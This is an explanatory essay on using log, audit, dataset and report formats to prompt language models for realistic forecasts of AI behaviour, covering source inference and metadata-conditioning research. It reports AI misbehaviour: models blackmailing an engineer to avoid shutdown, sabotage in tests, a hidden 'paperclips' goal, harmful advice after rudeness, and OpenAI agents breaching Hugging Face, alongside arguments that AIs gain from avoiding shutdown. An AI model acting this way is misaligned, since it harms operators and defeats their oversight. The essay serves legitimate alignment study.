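# Prompting text predictors with logs, records and reports instead of stories

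## Why would a text predictor turn an account of an AI into a drama?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Researchers sometimes use one to predict what an AI system would do in some situation. They write the opening of an account of such a system in that situation and read the model's continuation as the prediction. The continuation can turn into a drama in which the system hides something, resists its operators or makes a threat. One proposed remedy is to write the opening as a working record, such as an operational log, an audit record, a row of a dataset or a dry technical report, rather than as a story. Whether that should help depends on why the model produces drama.

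### What the model learned to predict

Developers build these models in stages. In the first, pretraining, they gather an enormous collection of documents, cut each one into tokens (words or fragments of words), and adjust the model until it gives high probability to the token that in fact came next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

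A model that learned to predict one token at a time also implicitly assigns a probability to any document. A model with only this training is called a base model.

Learning to predict text teaches a model a lot, even though the task sounds narrow. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives two examples. Continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 takes some grasp of multiplication. If a story is about a man whose former colleague wants him to recommend her for a job he is secretly seeking, continuing it takes some model of what he wants.

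A second stage, post-training, turns a base model into a chat-trained model. Developers supply dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the model toward the Assistant replies they prefer. Either kind of model is a text predictor when someone uses it to predict what a document will contain.

Conditioning means fixing some text, usually a prompt, and sampling the model's predictions of what follows. Before post-training became routine, Askell and colleagues used conditioning alone to get a rudimentary assistant. They gave a model fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully, followed by a new question, and the most probable continuation was another helpful answer.

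### The camera

A language model forecasts the text that ends up in training data, so it is slightly wrong to say that it forecasts the world. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, compares it to a predictor that forecasts what a security camera will show. If someone tampers with the camera, a perfect predictor forecasts the tampered image. A language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training data. Somebody writes something down, it reaches the internet, and a developer scrapes it, filters it and cuts it into tokens.

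Events that nobody writes about leave no direct trace in that output. A prompt can supply a report that a server restarted, but not the fact itself. Hubinger and colleagues call conditioning on such a report an observation conditional. The model has to infer which hidden circumstances most probably produced the report, and its answer depends on what else it has learned. Their example is a report that Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A predictor that has learned little about him might infer that he went home to his family, but one that has learned he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake.

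The hidden circumstances include what kind of document this is, who wrote it and why. The model's implicit estimate of these is called source inference. Suppose a document opens with this invented sentence, "At 02:14 the scheduling system stopped accepting commands from the control room." A good prediction of the next lines depends on the kind of document. In a novel, they might be "Marta tried the override again. On the wall display a sentence appeared that nobody had typed." In a maintenance note, they might be "Cause: expired certificate on gateway. Renewed 02:31. No further action."

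When the prompt leaves the source open, the model's forecast is a mixture:

P(event | prompt) = Σ P(source | prompt) · P(event | source, prompt)

with the sum running over the possible sources. Some made-up numbers show how this behaves. Suppose the system turns against its operators in half of all novels that open this way and in one in a thousand maintenance notes. A model that puts 70% on "novel" and 30% on "maintenance note" will give the revolt a probability of about 35%. Now suppose a better prompt brings "novel" down to 2%. The revolt falls to about 1.1%, which is still eleven times the rate in maintenance notes, and nine tenths of that 1.1% comes from the novels. For rare events a small leftover suspicion of fiction can swamp everything else.

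A continuation in which something striking happens because the inferred kind of document favours striking events is a dramatic completion. It need not be a malfunction, since it may be an excellent forecast of a novel. It goes wrong when the person reading it wanted a realistic prediction, meaning one whose probabilities match how often the event happens in the situation described. (A realistic prediction can be alarming too, if the situation is one where alarming things happen often.)

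Marks and colleagues report an undramatic example of source inference. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, a chat-trained model, the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a user's turn in a chat. Instead of writing a poem, the model closed a quotation mark and some brackets, then continued with the metadata of a Jupyter notebook, a file format that mixes code and text. It gave the name of the programming language, its version and the file extension. Without the chat formatting, the sentence was apparently most likely to appear in a field inside a file.

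### Why the camera favours incident

Fiction needs conflict, and an AI character is a convenient source of it. A novel about a scheduling system that always works correctly would have no plot. Reporters cover unusual events, so they write about an outage but not about a year without one. People who run a system that works have little reason to write about it, and even less to publish what they write. This argument is based on how each kind of text gets made, not on a count of documents, but it would be surprising if it were wrong.

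Research also adds dramatic accounts of AI to the text that later models are trained on. Anthropic's best-known demonstration of AI misbehaviour is a test in which a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. A member of the company's alignment-science team, quoted in Willison (2026), said the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Anthropic found that during training Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's earlier experiments, probably because it had trained on the published transcripts.

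The slant varies with the kind of AI described, though. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the examples of actual chatbots in pretraining text are overwhelmingly well-behaved, while discussion of future superintelligent systems dwells on misalignment, meaning AIs that act against their developers' intentions. If that is right, a prompt about a customer-service bot and a prompt about "an advanced autonomous AI" draw on quite different parts of the training text, even if the two systems do the same job.

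### Does the slant reach behaviour?

Anthropic thinks text predictors do this, and its main evidence is the blackmail test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for why Claude 4 models chose blackmail. The training meant to make the model helpful and harmless might have encouraged it by accident, some other part of post-training might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have failed to cover the situation, so that the model fell back on expectations from pretraining. They now think the third explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the blackmail test has the model working on its own with tools. In their account, Claude views a prompt outside the familiar setting as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continues with what an AI would do in one.

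A related test, built around the sabotage of cancer research, supports this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the prompt had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This fits the idea that the name "Claude" links the text to a character shaped by post-training, and that another name weakens the link. The name gave only partial protection, since the rate of misbehavior under "Claude" was still quite high.

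Their other evidence comes from changing the expectations themselves. The team took a base model, trained it further on synthetic fiction in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written description of the character it wants), and then gave it generic chat training. Although the stories weren't about blackmail, training on 14 million tokens of them significantly lowered misbehaviour on these tests. Training on a larger set, which mixed such stories with documents about the constitution, brought the blackmail rate down from 65% to 19%. That drop can't be credited to the stories alone, but adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut blackmail and related misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone.

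Anthropic made a stronger claim in public. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports a post on X in which the company said it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments don't establish this, because they add good stories about AI without removing the bad ones.

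For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model saw ordinary web text. Another saw the same text after a filter had removed general discussion of AI and hostile depictions of intelligent non-human entities. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. Two more saw the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, ranging from research papers and news articles to science fiction, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs chose the bad action in one model's documents and the good action in the other's. The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI with aims of its own. There were two sets of these questions, and the synthetic documents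 covered the situations in only one.

| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The filtered row is the best evidence that ordinary writing about AI pushes a model's expectations of AI in a bad direction. The third row is weaker evidence than it looks, because random guessing between two options would score 50%, and both the ordinary model and the one with extra bad examples scored close to that. The extra bad examples also made no difference on situations they didn't cover. After post-training, the model with extra bad examples scored better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that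 early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. The good examples still had an effect after post-training, when the model trained on them chose badly 9% of the time with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, against 34% for the ordinary one.

Tice and colleagues got a result that is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. Training on fiction with admirable AIs in it, including public-domain novels rewritten to contain one (such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion), worked far worse than training on their synthetic documents. They suggest this is because the synthetic documents closely resembled the test questions, and because many of the tokens in long stories go to plot and scenery. Anthropic's stories narrated the AI's reasons for its actions, which may explain the difference, but nobody has compared the two sets directly. Tice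 and colleagues also had the resources for only one training run per condition, and their test, a choice between two written options, is very different from an AI doing actual work.

### Other explanations for the same data

Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher whose 2025 essay Tice and colleagues cite for the term "self-fulfilling misalignment", told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He noted that observed misbehaviour matches earlier online speculation suspiciously well, which could be because the speculation was right, because researchers find only what they look for, or because the speculation helped cause the misbehaviour.

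*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* is a sharper critique, named after the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about. The essay accepts that models pick up behaviour from characters in their training text, but disputes that *evil-AI* text is to blame for the blackmail. In the discussion below the essay, the critic sketches two rival explanations that fit Anthropic's results equally well.

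In the first account, the details of the test led the model to blackmail. The test places a compromising secret next to a threat of shutdown, and a story's writer includes such details because a character will use them. The model has read many stories in which one human blackmails another, and it casts itself as the disgruntled employee, so this account doesn't depend on stories about villainous AIs. In the second account, reinforcement learning during post-training left the model with a weak drive towards power, and blackmail served that drive. A large number of stories about admirable AIs could have overcome either cause, so their success doesn't show which account is right.

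A defender of Anthropic replied that the cause and the cure are separate questions. Other training data can work better than stories as a cure, but that is little evidence about the cause. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, got very low rates from only 3 million tokens of chats in which the model advises a user on an ethical dilemma. And if stories change behaviour at all after ordinary chat training, then expectations from pretraining matter. The same defender conceded that Anthropic had not shown evil-AI stories to be the cause, and guessed that role-play and the contrived props also had big effects. That reading of the evidence seems about right.

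Each rival has some independent support. *Story Imprinting* (2026) supports the first. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories about people who give advice, none of which included an AI. In 100 of the stories, the adviser is insulted and then begins to mix harmful advice with the good. Afterwards the model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. When all 6,000 stories were harmless, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. Stories about humans can therefore shape how an AI assistant behaves, at least when they are used in concentrated fine-tuning after the main training. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) gives the second rival thin support. It reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic records of tool use, with no fiction involved, raised its rates of leaking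 and blackmail, and that filtering the data did not meaningfully lower them. However, blackmail stayed under 3% throughout.

An older objection, which the hyperstition essay also raises, is that an AI with almost any goal has reason to avoid shutdown and gather power, because both help it achieve the goal. If so, a capable model could do both without copying a fictional villain, and some continuations that look like melodrama could be sound forecasts.

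These disagreements affect whether changing the form of the prompt will improve the forecast. If the drama comes from source inference, a prompt that doesn't look like a story should weaken it, whether the model learned it from robot villains or from human blackmailers. If the drama comes from a drive that reinforcement learning instilled, there is no obvious reason why a prompt that looks like a log would remove it. And if the dramatic forecast was correct, a prompt that suppresses the drama makes the forecast worse.

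### What a chat-trained model still predicts

Marks and colleagues argue that post-training largely leaves prediction in place, so all of this still matters for chatbots. Under their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. A chatbot's reply is then still a prediction of what the Assistant would write next. Since the Assistant is an AI, the model draws on the text about AIs in its training data. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips", the stock goal of the runaway AI in thought experiments. They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded that particular goal.

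They also describe a possibility they call narrative agency. The Assistant might be a perfectly decent character in a story that is heading somewhere bad, like the hero of *Breaking Bad* in the early episodes. The bad turn would then come from the narrative, and studying the Assistant's character would not reveal it. A dramatic completion is close to this.

Marks and colleagues say they don't know how complete their account is. The possibilities range from a neutral simulator, where all the goals belong to the characters, to a model that has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. *Story Imprinting* notes that its results may conflict with the account, because in them the Assistant took on traits from purely human characters.

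In one of their experiments, a user proposes to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the model will work out a dice probability; if tails, it will calculate how to poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, its base model typically gave each outcome the correct probability of about 50%. Post-training had biased the forecast of an outside event towards the outcome the Assistant prefers. A chat-trained model that continues an account of an AI may therefore have a second bias, which could make the account too tame.

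## How is a documentary frame built, and why should it shift the prediction?

A documentary frame is a prompt written as a working record, while a narrative frame is one written as a story, with characters, tension and an expected turn. Both can contain the same facts. Suppose a telecoms company has an AI system answering customers' questions, and on Friday a newer model will replace it. Somebody wants to use a text predictor to estimate how likely the old system is to interfere with the replacement. None of the five openings below comes from a real company.

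### One scenario, five documents

Here is the story version:

> The support floor was dark except for one screen. Ada had answered eleven million questions in four years, and nobody had told her about Friday. At 11:52 she opened the migration ticket.

Almost every choice in this opening points to trouble. The system has a name and a pronoun, people are keeping something from it, there is a deadline, and the passage breaks off just as the secret comes out. Few writers would then have Ada return to the billing queries. To get a prediction, the user has to sample a continuation, read it and decide whether what happens in it counts as interference.

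The operational log looks like this:

```
2025-03-14 15:00:04 INFO support-agent v3.8 queue=41 resolved=212 escalated=9
2025-03-14 16:00:03 INFO support-agent v3.8 queue=38 resolved=197 escalated=11
2025-03-14 16:12:40 INFO CHG-2207 replace v3.8 with v4.0, start 18:00
2025-03-14 17:00:04 INFO support-agent v3.8 queue=44 resolved=205 escalated=8
2025-03-14 18:00:01 INFO CHG-2207 started
2025-03-14 18:04:37
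```

The timestamps and fixed fields shift the prediction most, because they indicate that a program wrote a line every hour, whether or not anything interesting had happened. The user reads the prediction at the next word, the severity level, which is INFO if the replacement went normally and WARN or ERROR if it didn't. The prompt stops before that word because extending it to "INFO CHG-2207 status=" and reading the status instead would give away most of the answer. The severity level is a coarse measure, since a full disk also produces an ERROR.

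Whoever writes the frame also chooses its year. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they carried a date after 2022, even if it had accepted the same excerpts with an earlier date. The pattern was inconsistent (an article rejected with the year 2050 might be accepted with 2100), and the paper concludes only tentatively that models of that generation treat text about the future as fiction. If they do, a model may treat a log dated next year as fiction, which the log format was meant to prevent.

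An audit record of the same event might read:

```
Control: retirement of automated agents
Selection: every tenth replacement scheduled in Q1 2025, by change number
Item 7 of 12: CHG-2207, support-agent v3.8 to v4.0, 14 March 2025
Examined: change ticket, access log, 40 transcripts
Outgoing agent interfered with replacement (Y/N):
```

Its most useful line is the sampling rule, which counters the habit of writing up only what went wrong. If interference happens in one replacement in a thousand, and half of those cases get a write-up but only one in 200 uneventful replacements does, then interference features in about 9% of the write-ups, roughly ninety times its true frequency. If every tenth replacement gets a write-up regardless of what happened, the share is one in a thousand, which matches the true rate. The word "scheduled" also matters, because a sample of *completed* replacements would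 leave out any that the old system had stopped. The letter that the predictor writes after the colon is its prediction.

A dataset entry needs its neighbours and its header row:

```
case,system,sector,notice_days,tickets_last_day,interfered
0411,invoice-matcher,retail,14,880,0
0412,support-agent,banking,3,1204,0
0413,triage-bot,insurance,7,415,0
0414,support-agent,telecoms,1,1632,
```

The header defines what the last column may contain, and the number of commas leaves no room for anything else. The uneventful rows above case 0414 make it one case among many. The user reads the prediction after the final comma.

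And a technical report:

> Methods. The study covers all 1,240 replacements of customer-support agents at 31 companies between January 2024 and March 2025. Two reviewers read each outgoing agent's logs for its last 72 hours and marked any attempt to delay or prevent the replacement. Results. The number of agents that made such an attempt was

Like the sampling rule in the audit, the methods here fix the population and define the event before any result appears. Dividing the next number by the sample size gives a rate, so "3" would mean about 0.24%. This frame answers a slightly different question from the others because it gives the frequency of interference across many companies, and the telecoms system is only one of the 1,240 cases.

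### Reading a probability from a field

With the story, the user can only get a probability by sampling many continuations and counting those that contain interference. This is slow for rare events. If the model gives interference a 1% probability, a batch of 100 continuations will contain no cases more than a third of the time. Sorting the continuations also takes judgement, because an AI that does something odd, such as sending all its customers a sad farewell, may not have interfered with anything.

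The audit record and the dataset entry avoid both problems because each has an outcome field, where the event appears as a value. If the prompt stops after the last comma of row 0414, the model's probability for the token "1" is the forecast, and a single run produces it. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) plotted a similar distribution in *CTRL* for the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Canberra got the highest probability, and Melbourne, Sydney, Brisbane, Darwin and Perth got smaller ones. Those smaller probabilities were a nuisance to the researchers, who wanted correct answers, but a forecaster needs them because a forecast includes unlikely outcomes.

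A few details can spoil the reading. The model will put some probability on tokens that the field doesn't allow, so the user rescales:

P(interfered) = p("1") / (p("0") + p("1"))

Rescaling the probabilities of "0" and "1" to sum to 100% is harmless if they already hold 95% of the probability. If they hold only 30%, most of the probability is on something else, perhaps a missing value, and the rescaled figure isn't very reliable.

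Short codes are better than phrases because the probabilities of a value's tokens multiply, so a long value such as "replaced_on_schedule" tends to get a lower probability just because it is long. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) handles this in a multiple-choice test by averaging the log-probability over the tokens of each option. That is a reasonable way to find the option the model ranks highest, but the averaged scores are no longer the probabilities of the options.

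Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's distribution before sampling. A temperature of T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T. Odds of 99 to 1 against interference become 9,801 to 1 at T = 0.5, and at T = 0 the model never produces the rarer token. A user who wants the model's own probability has to leave T at 1.

### When the rows give the answer

The three finished rows above case 0414 show what kind of file this is and what kind of value belongs in the last column. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, thought this was the main use of examples in a prompt. They found that GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, could do significantly better with no examples than with several. They suggested that examples help the model locate a task it has already learned, rather than teach it the task.

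But the rows also show a frequency. A forecaster who initially considered every rate of interference equally likely, and then saw n rows of "0", would give the next row a 1/(n + 2) chance of being "1". That is 20% after three rows, 5% after 18 and 1% after 98. If one of the three rows were "1" instead, the chance would be 40%. A language model won't follow this rule exactly, since its prediction also depends on what it has learned about AI systems and datasets, but it should move in the same direction.

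Real rows selected by some rule are evidence, and the model should use them. But if the prompt's author made the rows up, the model may return the author's own guess with false precision. To avoid this, a user could leave the outcome column blank in the neighbouring rows and define the codes in the header. The audit record above shows no results for items 1 to 6 for this reason. The user could also run the same query with different mixtures of zeros and ones. If the forecast closely follows the mixture, it contains little other information.

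### The source calculation

So far this has only described how the format of a record might affect the model's idea of its source. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

P(source | format) = P(format | source) · P(source) / Σ P(format | s) · P(s)

where the sum runs over all the possible sources s. The numbers in the next table are made up for illustration. They concern texts about a misbehaving AI, and "rebels" stands for any serious action against the operators.

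| | Fiction | Reportage | Working records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of such texts | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that the AI rebels next | 60% | 30% | 1% |
| Chance of a log format | 2% | 1% | 70% |
| Share, given a log format | 14% | 4% | 82% |
| Chance of a dramatic line | 20% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Share, given a log format and a dramatic line | 92% | 6% | 3% |

Before the model has seen any format, predicted rebellion is 0.6 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 45%. A log format is 35 times as likely in working records as in fiction, so seeing one shifts the odds from 6 to 1 in favour of fiction to nearly 6 to 1 in favour of records. Predicted rebellion falls to about 10%, although no fact about the AI has changed.

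Suppose the log has one more line: "18:04:37 WARN support-agent v3.8: I know what happens at 18:05." Such a line is 200 times as likely in fiction as in a working record, which more than cancels the factor of 35. The probability of fiction rises to about 92%, and predicted rebellion rises to about 57%, compared with 45% at the start. A log with one dramatic line therefore does worse here than no log at all. Probably the most practical lesson for someone writing a documentary frame is that ten more dull fields may not make up for one sentence that sounds like fiction.

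(The table keeps the 1% for working records fixed even after the dramatic line. In reality a strange line in a genuine log would also be some evidence of strange events.)

The result depends a good deal on the starting shares. If the three sources had been equally common, the log format would have brought predicted rebellion down to about 3% instead of 10%. Nobody knows the right shares for a given model, and they may be quite different for an ordinary customer-service bot and for "an advanced autonomous AI" (see the previous section).

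A second feature, such as realistic change numbers, adds much less evidence than the first, because a novelist who imitates a log will usually imitate the change numbers too. Counting the change numbers as another factor of 35 would put predicted rebellion at 1.3%, which is too low. If half of the fictional and journalistic logs have realistic change numbers and 90% of the genuine ones do, adding them lowers the prediction only from 10% to about 7%. The remaining 7% comes mostly from fiction written in the form of records, where rebellion may well be more common than the 60% in the table.

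*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of a post titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be a serious work or an April Fools' joke. More formatting wouldn't show which it is. The paper proposes conditioning on other observations: the post is still up on later days, it didn't appear on 1 April, specialists elsewhere analyse its contents in detail, and researchers have signed testimonials with cryptographic keys. Each of these would be unlikely if the post were a joke. In the telecoms case, the equivalent would be a support ticket, an invoice and a staff rota that all mention the same Friday changeover in passing.

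Whether real models do anything like this calculation is an empirical question. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same sum over sources as a simplified account of an ordinary language model trained on a mix of Wikipedia and Reddit. They point out that whoever writes the context controls the model's belief about the source, since a few Reddit-like sentences could put it into a "Reddit mode". They offer this as motivation for their design and don't measure it.

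### Earlier uses of the idea

The method dates from about 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. GPT-3 wasn't trained to follow instructions, so users had to come up with a document that would naturally continue with the text they wanted. The pseudonymous researcher Janus, who spent hundreds of hours with GPT-3, recommended this approach in general. To have the model sort a list of numbers, Janus wrote a prompt that looked like a tutorial on Python's sort function, and got better results than OpenAI had reported. The format helps because a tutorial would show the correctly sorted list next.

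The principle applies to stories as well as records. Reynolds and McDonell also discuss how a prompt can use narratives and cultural anchors to convey its author's intent. If the goal is a wise answer, a conversation with a well-known sage may be the best document to write. Logs and audits suit someone who wants to know how often something happens.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives an early example that compares two prompts for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model with post-training. The first prompt was the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The continuation began "Unfortunately, there is no single solution to the AI alignment problem", followed by generalities about defining goals. That is a sound prediction, since a document with that title would probably not contain a full solution. The second prompt added "ARC Technical Report:" before the same title, where ARC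 is the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. This time the continuation had an introduction and the sentence "This report presents a full solution to the AI alignment problem."

Three added words changed the kind of document the model continued, but the quoted text only promises a solution. The researchers note that they obtained a prediction of an article that *claims* to solve the problem, which may not be the model's best attempt at solving it. The example is also weak evidence because it consists of one output per prompt, at temperature zero, from a model whose post-training complicates the interpretation. The base model they tried tended to repeat itself at that setting. They had previously used a future date instead of the ARC label, but dropped that example when further tests convinced them that the effect wasn't clearly real.

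### Metadata

Anyone, including a novelist, can type a timestamp or the words "ARC Technical Report", so neither proves where a document came from. Metadata is information about a document, such as its address, date or author, attached to its text. It can be stronger evidence of the source than anything in the text if the developer's own software attaches it during training, because the document's author then can't control it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* contrasts seeing the words "New York Times" above an article with observing that the article appeared at nytimes.com.

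Suppose the illustrative calculation uses a label reading "operations archive" instead of the log format. The label appears on 70% of working records and, by mistake, on one in 10,000 works of fiction or reportage. Predicted rebellion drops to about 1.1%, almost the rate for genuine records. The dramatic line now raises it to only about 10%, compared with 57% with the log format.

A label like this works only to the extent that the model treats it as accurate. A good predictor allows for mislabelling, so the paper advises developers to keep the metadata in training as accurate as possible and to make its accuracy obvious. The model should then treat even a false label in a later prompt as true, since it has seen only true ones. The paper also relays a suggestion from McDonell and Reynolds to insert the metadata at random points in training documents. A user could then stop a prompt anywhere,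 open a metadata tag and see which address and date the model predicts, which would directly show what source it infers for the text.

CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model from Salesforce, was an early working version. Keskar and colleagues put a "control code" at the start of every training sequence to name the collection the text came from. After training, the same two words could lead to very different documents depending on the code. With the code for horror stories, "A knife" continued into a scene with screaming and a weeping spider. With the code for product reviews, it became "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well", followed by a rating of 4.0.

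Web addresses also worked as codes, even for pages that never existed. Given an invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush and Blair when the address contained the year 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. An address ending in "star-spotted" produced text about astronomy when it used CNN's domain and about a sighting of Winona Ryder when it used an entertainment site's. These are selected samples, not measurements, but such differences would be hard to get by chance.

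The codes also let Keskar and colleagues estimate where a piece of text came from. They computed its probability under each code and ranked the likely sources by Bayes' rule. They treated all sources as equally common beforehand, because using their true shares of the training data gave too much weight to the largest collections. The rankings were sensitive to small changes in the text. Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." changed the top source from a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions to one for simple explanations. A documentary frame could be just as sensitive to details its author never considered.

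In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain in front of it for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that their models, unlike CTRL, could work without a code. Their main aim was efficiency, and a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the average test score of a model trained the usual way while using 33% less data.

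Their more interesting experiment for documentary frames came after training. They invented a suitable web address for each test, such as a quiz site's for factual questions, and put it before the prompt. The ordinary model's average score barely rose, from 55.7 to 55.8, while that of the model trained with addresses rose from 56.7 to 57.2. The choice of address mattered more on a test of common sense with no examples in the prompt. There, the model trained with addresses scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan (a forum known for offensive posts) and 60.9% with a trivia site's address. A label for the source can therefore affect whether an answer is correct as well as how it sounds.

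Addresses did still affect the ordinary model's output. When Gao and colleagues had both models write freely after Wikipedia's address, a classifier found less toxic language from each, though the drop was larger in the model trained on addresses. So a label typed into an ordinary model's prompt seems to change its style more readily than its accuracy. That would be a worry for documentary frames, which could give a prediction the style of a log while its content still followed the conventions of fiction. But the evidence comes from small models with one training run per condition, and a plain label may help current models much more.

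Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) later couldn't reproduce the two-stage method's results in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, possibly because their data, model and tests were different. They found that full web addresses sped up training, but the benefit appeared only when the test prompt contained five examples. Labels for a document's topic and format didn't speed up training, but they were effective for steering what the model wrote. In this literature, a format label is the closest equivalent to telling a model "this is a log".

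They also tried turning the steering up. Their method takes the model's distribution with the label, divides it by the distribution without, and raises the ratio to a power γ:

P(x) ∝ P(x | no label) · [P(x | label) / P(x | no label)]^γ

At γ = 1 this is ordinary conditioning. A larger γ exaggerates whatever difference the label makes, and Fan and colleagues warn that the result is no longer a faithful probability distribution. This matters when reading forecasts from an outcome field. If a label lowers the predicted probability of rebellion from 45% to 10%, γ = 1.5 lowers it to about 4%, and the extra six-point drop comes from the choice of γ, not from anything the model learned.

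*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) soon overturned the finding that only web addresses speed up training. A finely graded quality score gave the same saving, letting a model reach with 60 billion tokens of training what otherwise took 100 billion. The same score rounded to three levels had no noticeable effect, so detail seems to be what matters, at least for training. If that carries over to prompts, "change log of a telecoms support desk" should shift the prediction more than "log", but these experiments didn't test prompts.

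Training with metadata can also make a model's predictions worse when the metadata is missing. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* with artificial languages, so they knew the source of every sentence. Each sentence came from one of 32 grammars, and the metadata named some or all of the choices that defined the grammar. When the researchers supplied the metadata at test time, models trained with it predicted the text much better. Without it, those models did poorly on short prompts. Given five tokens of a sentence and no metadata, a model trained without metadata completed the sentence grammatically 81% of the time, while a model trained with full metadata never did. With 25 tokens, both succeeded more than 80% of the time.

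Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recover the grammar from a model's internal activity. Given five tokens of text, the classifiers performed only at chance level on models that had seen most or all of the metadata in training. The models trained without metadata had learned to infer the source from very little text, because the text was their only evidence of it. This is good evidence for source inference in a toy setting. It also suggests that a model trained with labels needs either a label or a long document to identify the source, and that a two-line log might not be enough.

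Mukherjee and colleagues ran the test closest to reading a forecast from a field. They trained models on news articles with the web address, country and continent at the top, and compared them with models trained on the same articles without those headings. They asked 1,700 questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which agency releases census figures, and gave the country only in the metadata fields. Each question came in a pair, with a different country and correct answer the second time. A model succeeded if its preference between the two answers moved the right way for both countries.

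| Model size | Trained without metadata | Trained with metadata |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% |

Every model in this comparison had the country fields in its prompt. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained without such fields still used them in about a fifth of the pairs, and training with them added less than three percentage points. Model size made a far bigger difference than metadata training. But three quarters of the pairs failed even in the best case, so the models' answers mostly didn't follow the field. A heading that is clear to a human reader can have little effect on a small model's prediction.

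Castillo and colleagues go furthest in moving information about the source out of the text. Their model, Mancelle-3B, has a separate channel that carries a description of the text to come, built from 844 units of meaning. The part of the model that writes text can read this channel but cannot alter it. They report that the channel steers output more strongly than prompts do on comparable open models, and that it still works under adversarial prompts that defeat the other methods. If such a channel could fix "working record" as the source, the dramatic line in the log could not switch the prediction back to fiction.

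This design is a problem for forecasting because, during training, the software computes the description from the same passage that the model is about to predict. A unit for "conflict" or "deception" would therefore describe the outcome as well as the source. A user who switched it off to get a sober log would partly decide the answer in advance, much like the author who fills a column with zeros.

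## What do logs, audits and reports record, and what do they leave out?

Even when a model treats the prompt as a genuine working record, it predicts what such records contain, which can differ a lot from what happens. Each entry exists because somebody either programmed software to write it or decided that an event was worth writing up.

### What causes an entry to exist

A log contains whatever programmers set the software to write. The telecoms log in the previous section has an hourly line because someone wanted to count the queue. If nobody set the software to detect a system's attempts to delay its replacement, a system that made ten could leave the same log as one that made none. Every line would be true, but a predictor trained on a million such logs would predict that old systems never interfere.

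Real logs can be patchy even about a major event. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task on their own) when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Actions and events may not be the same unit, so it's hard to say how much is missing.

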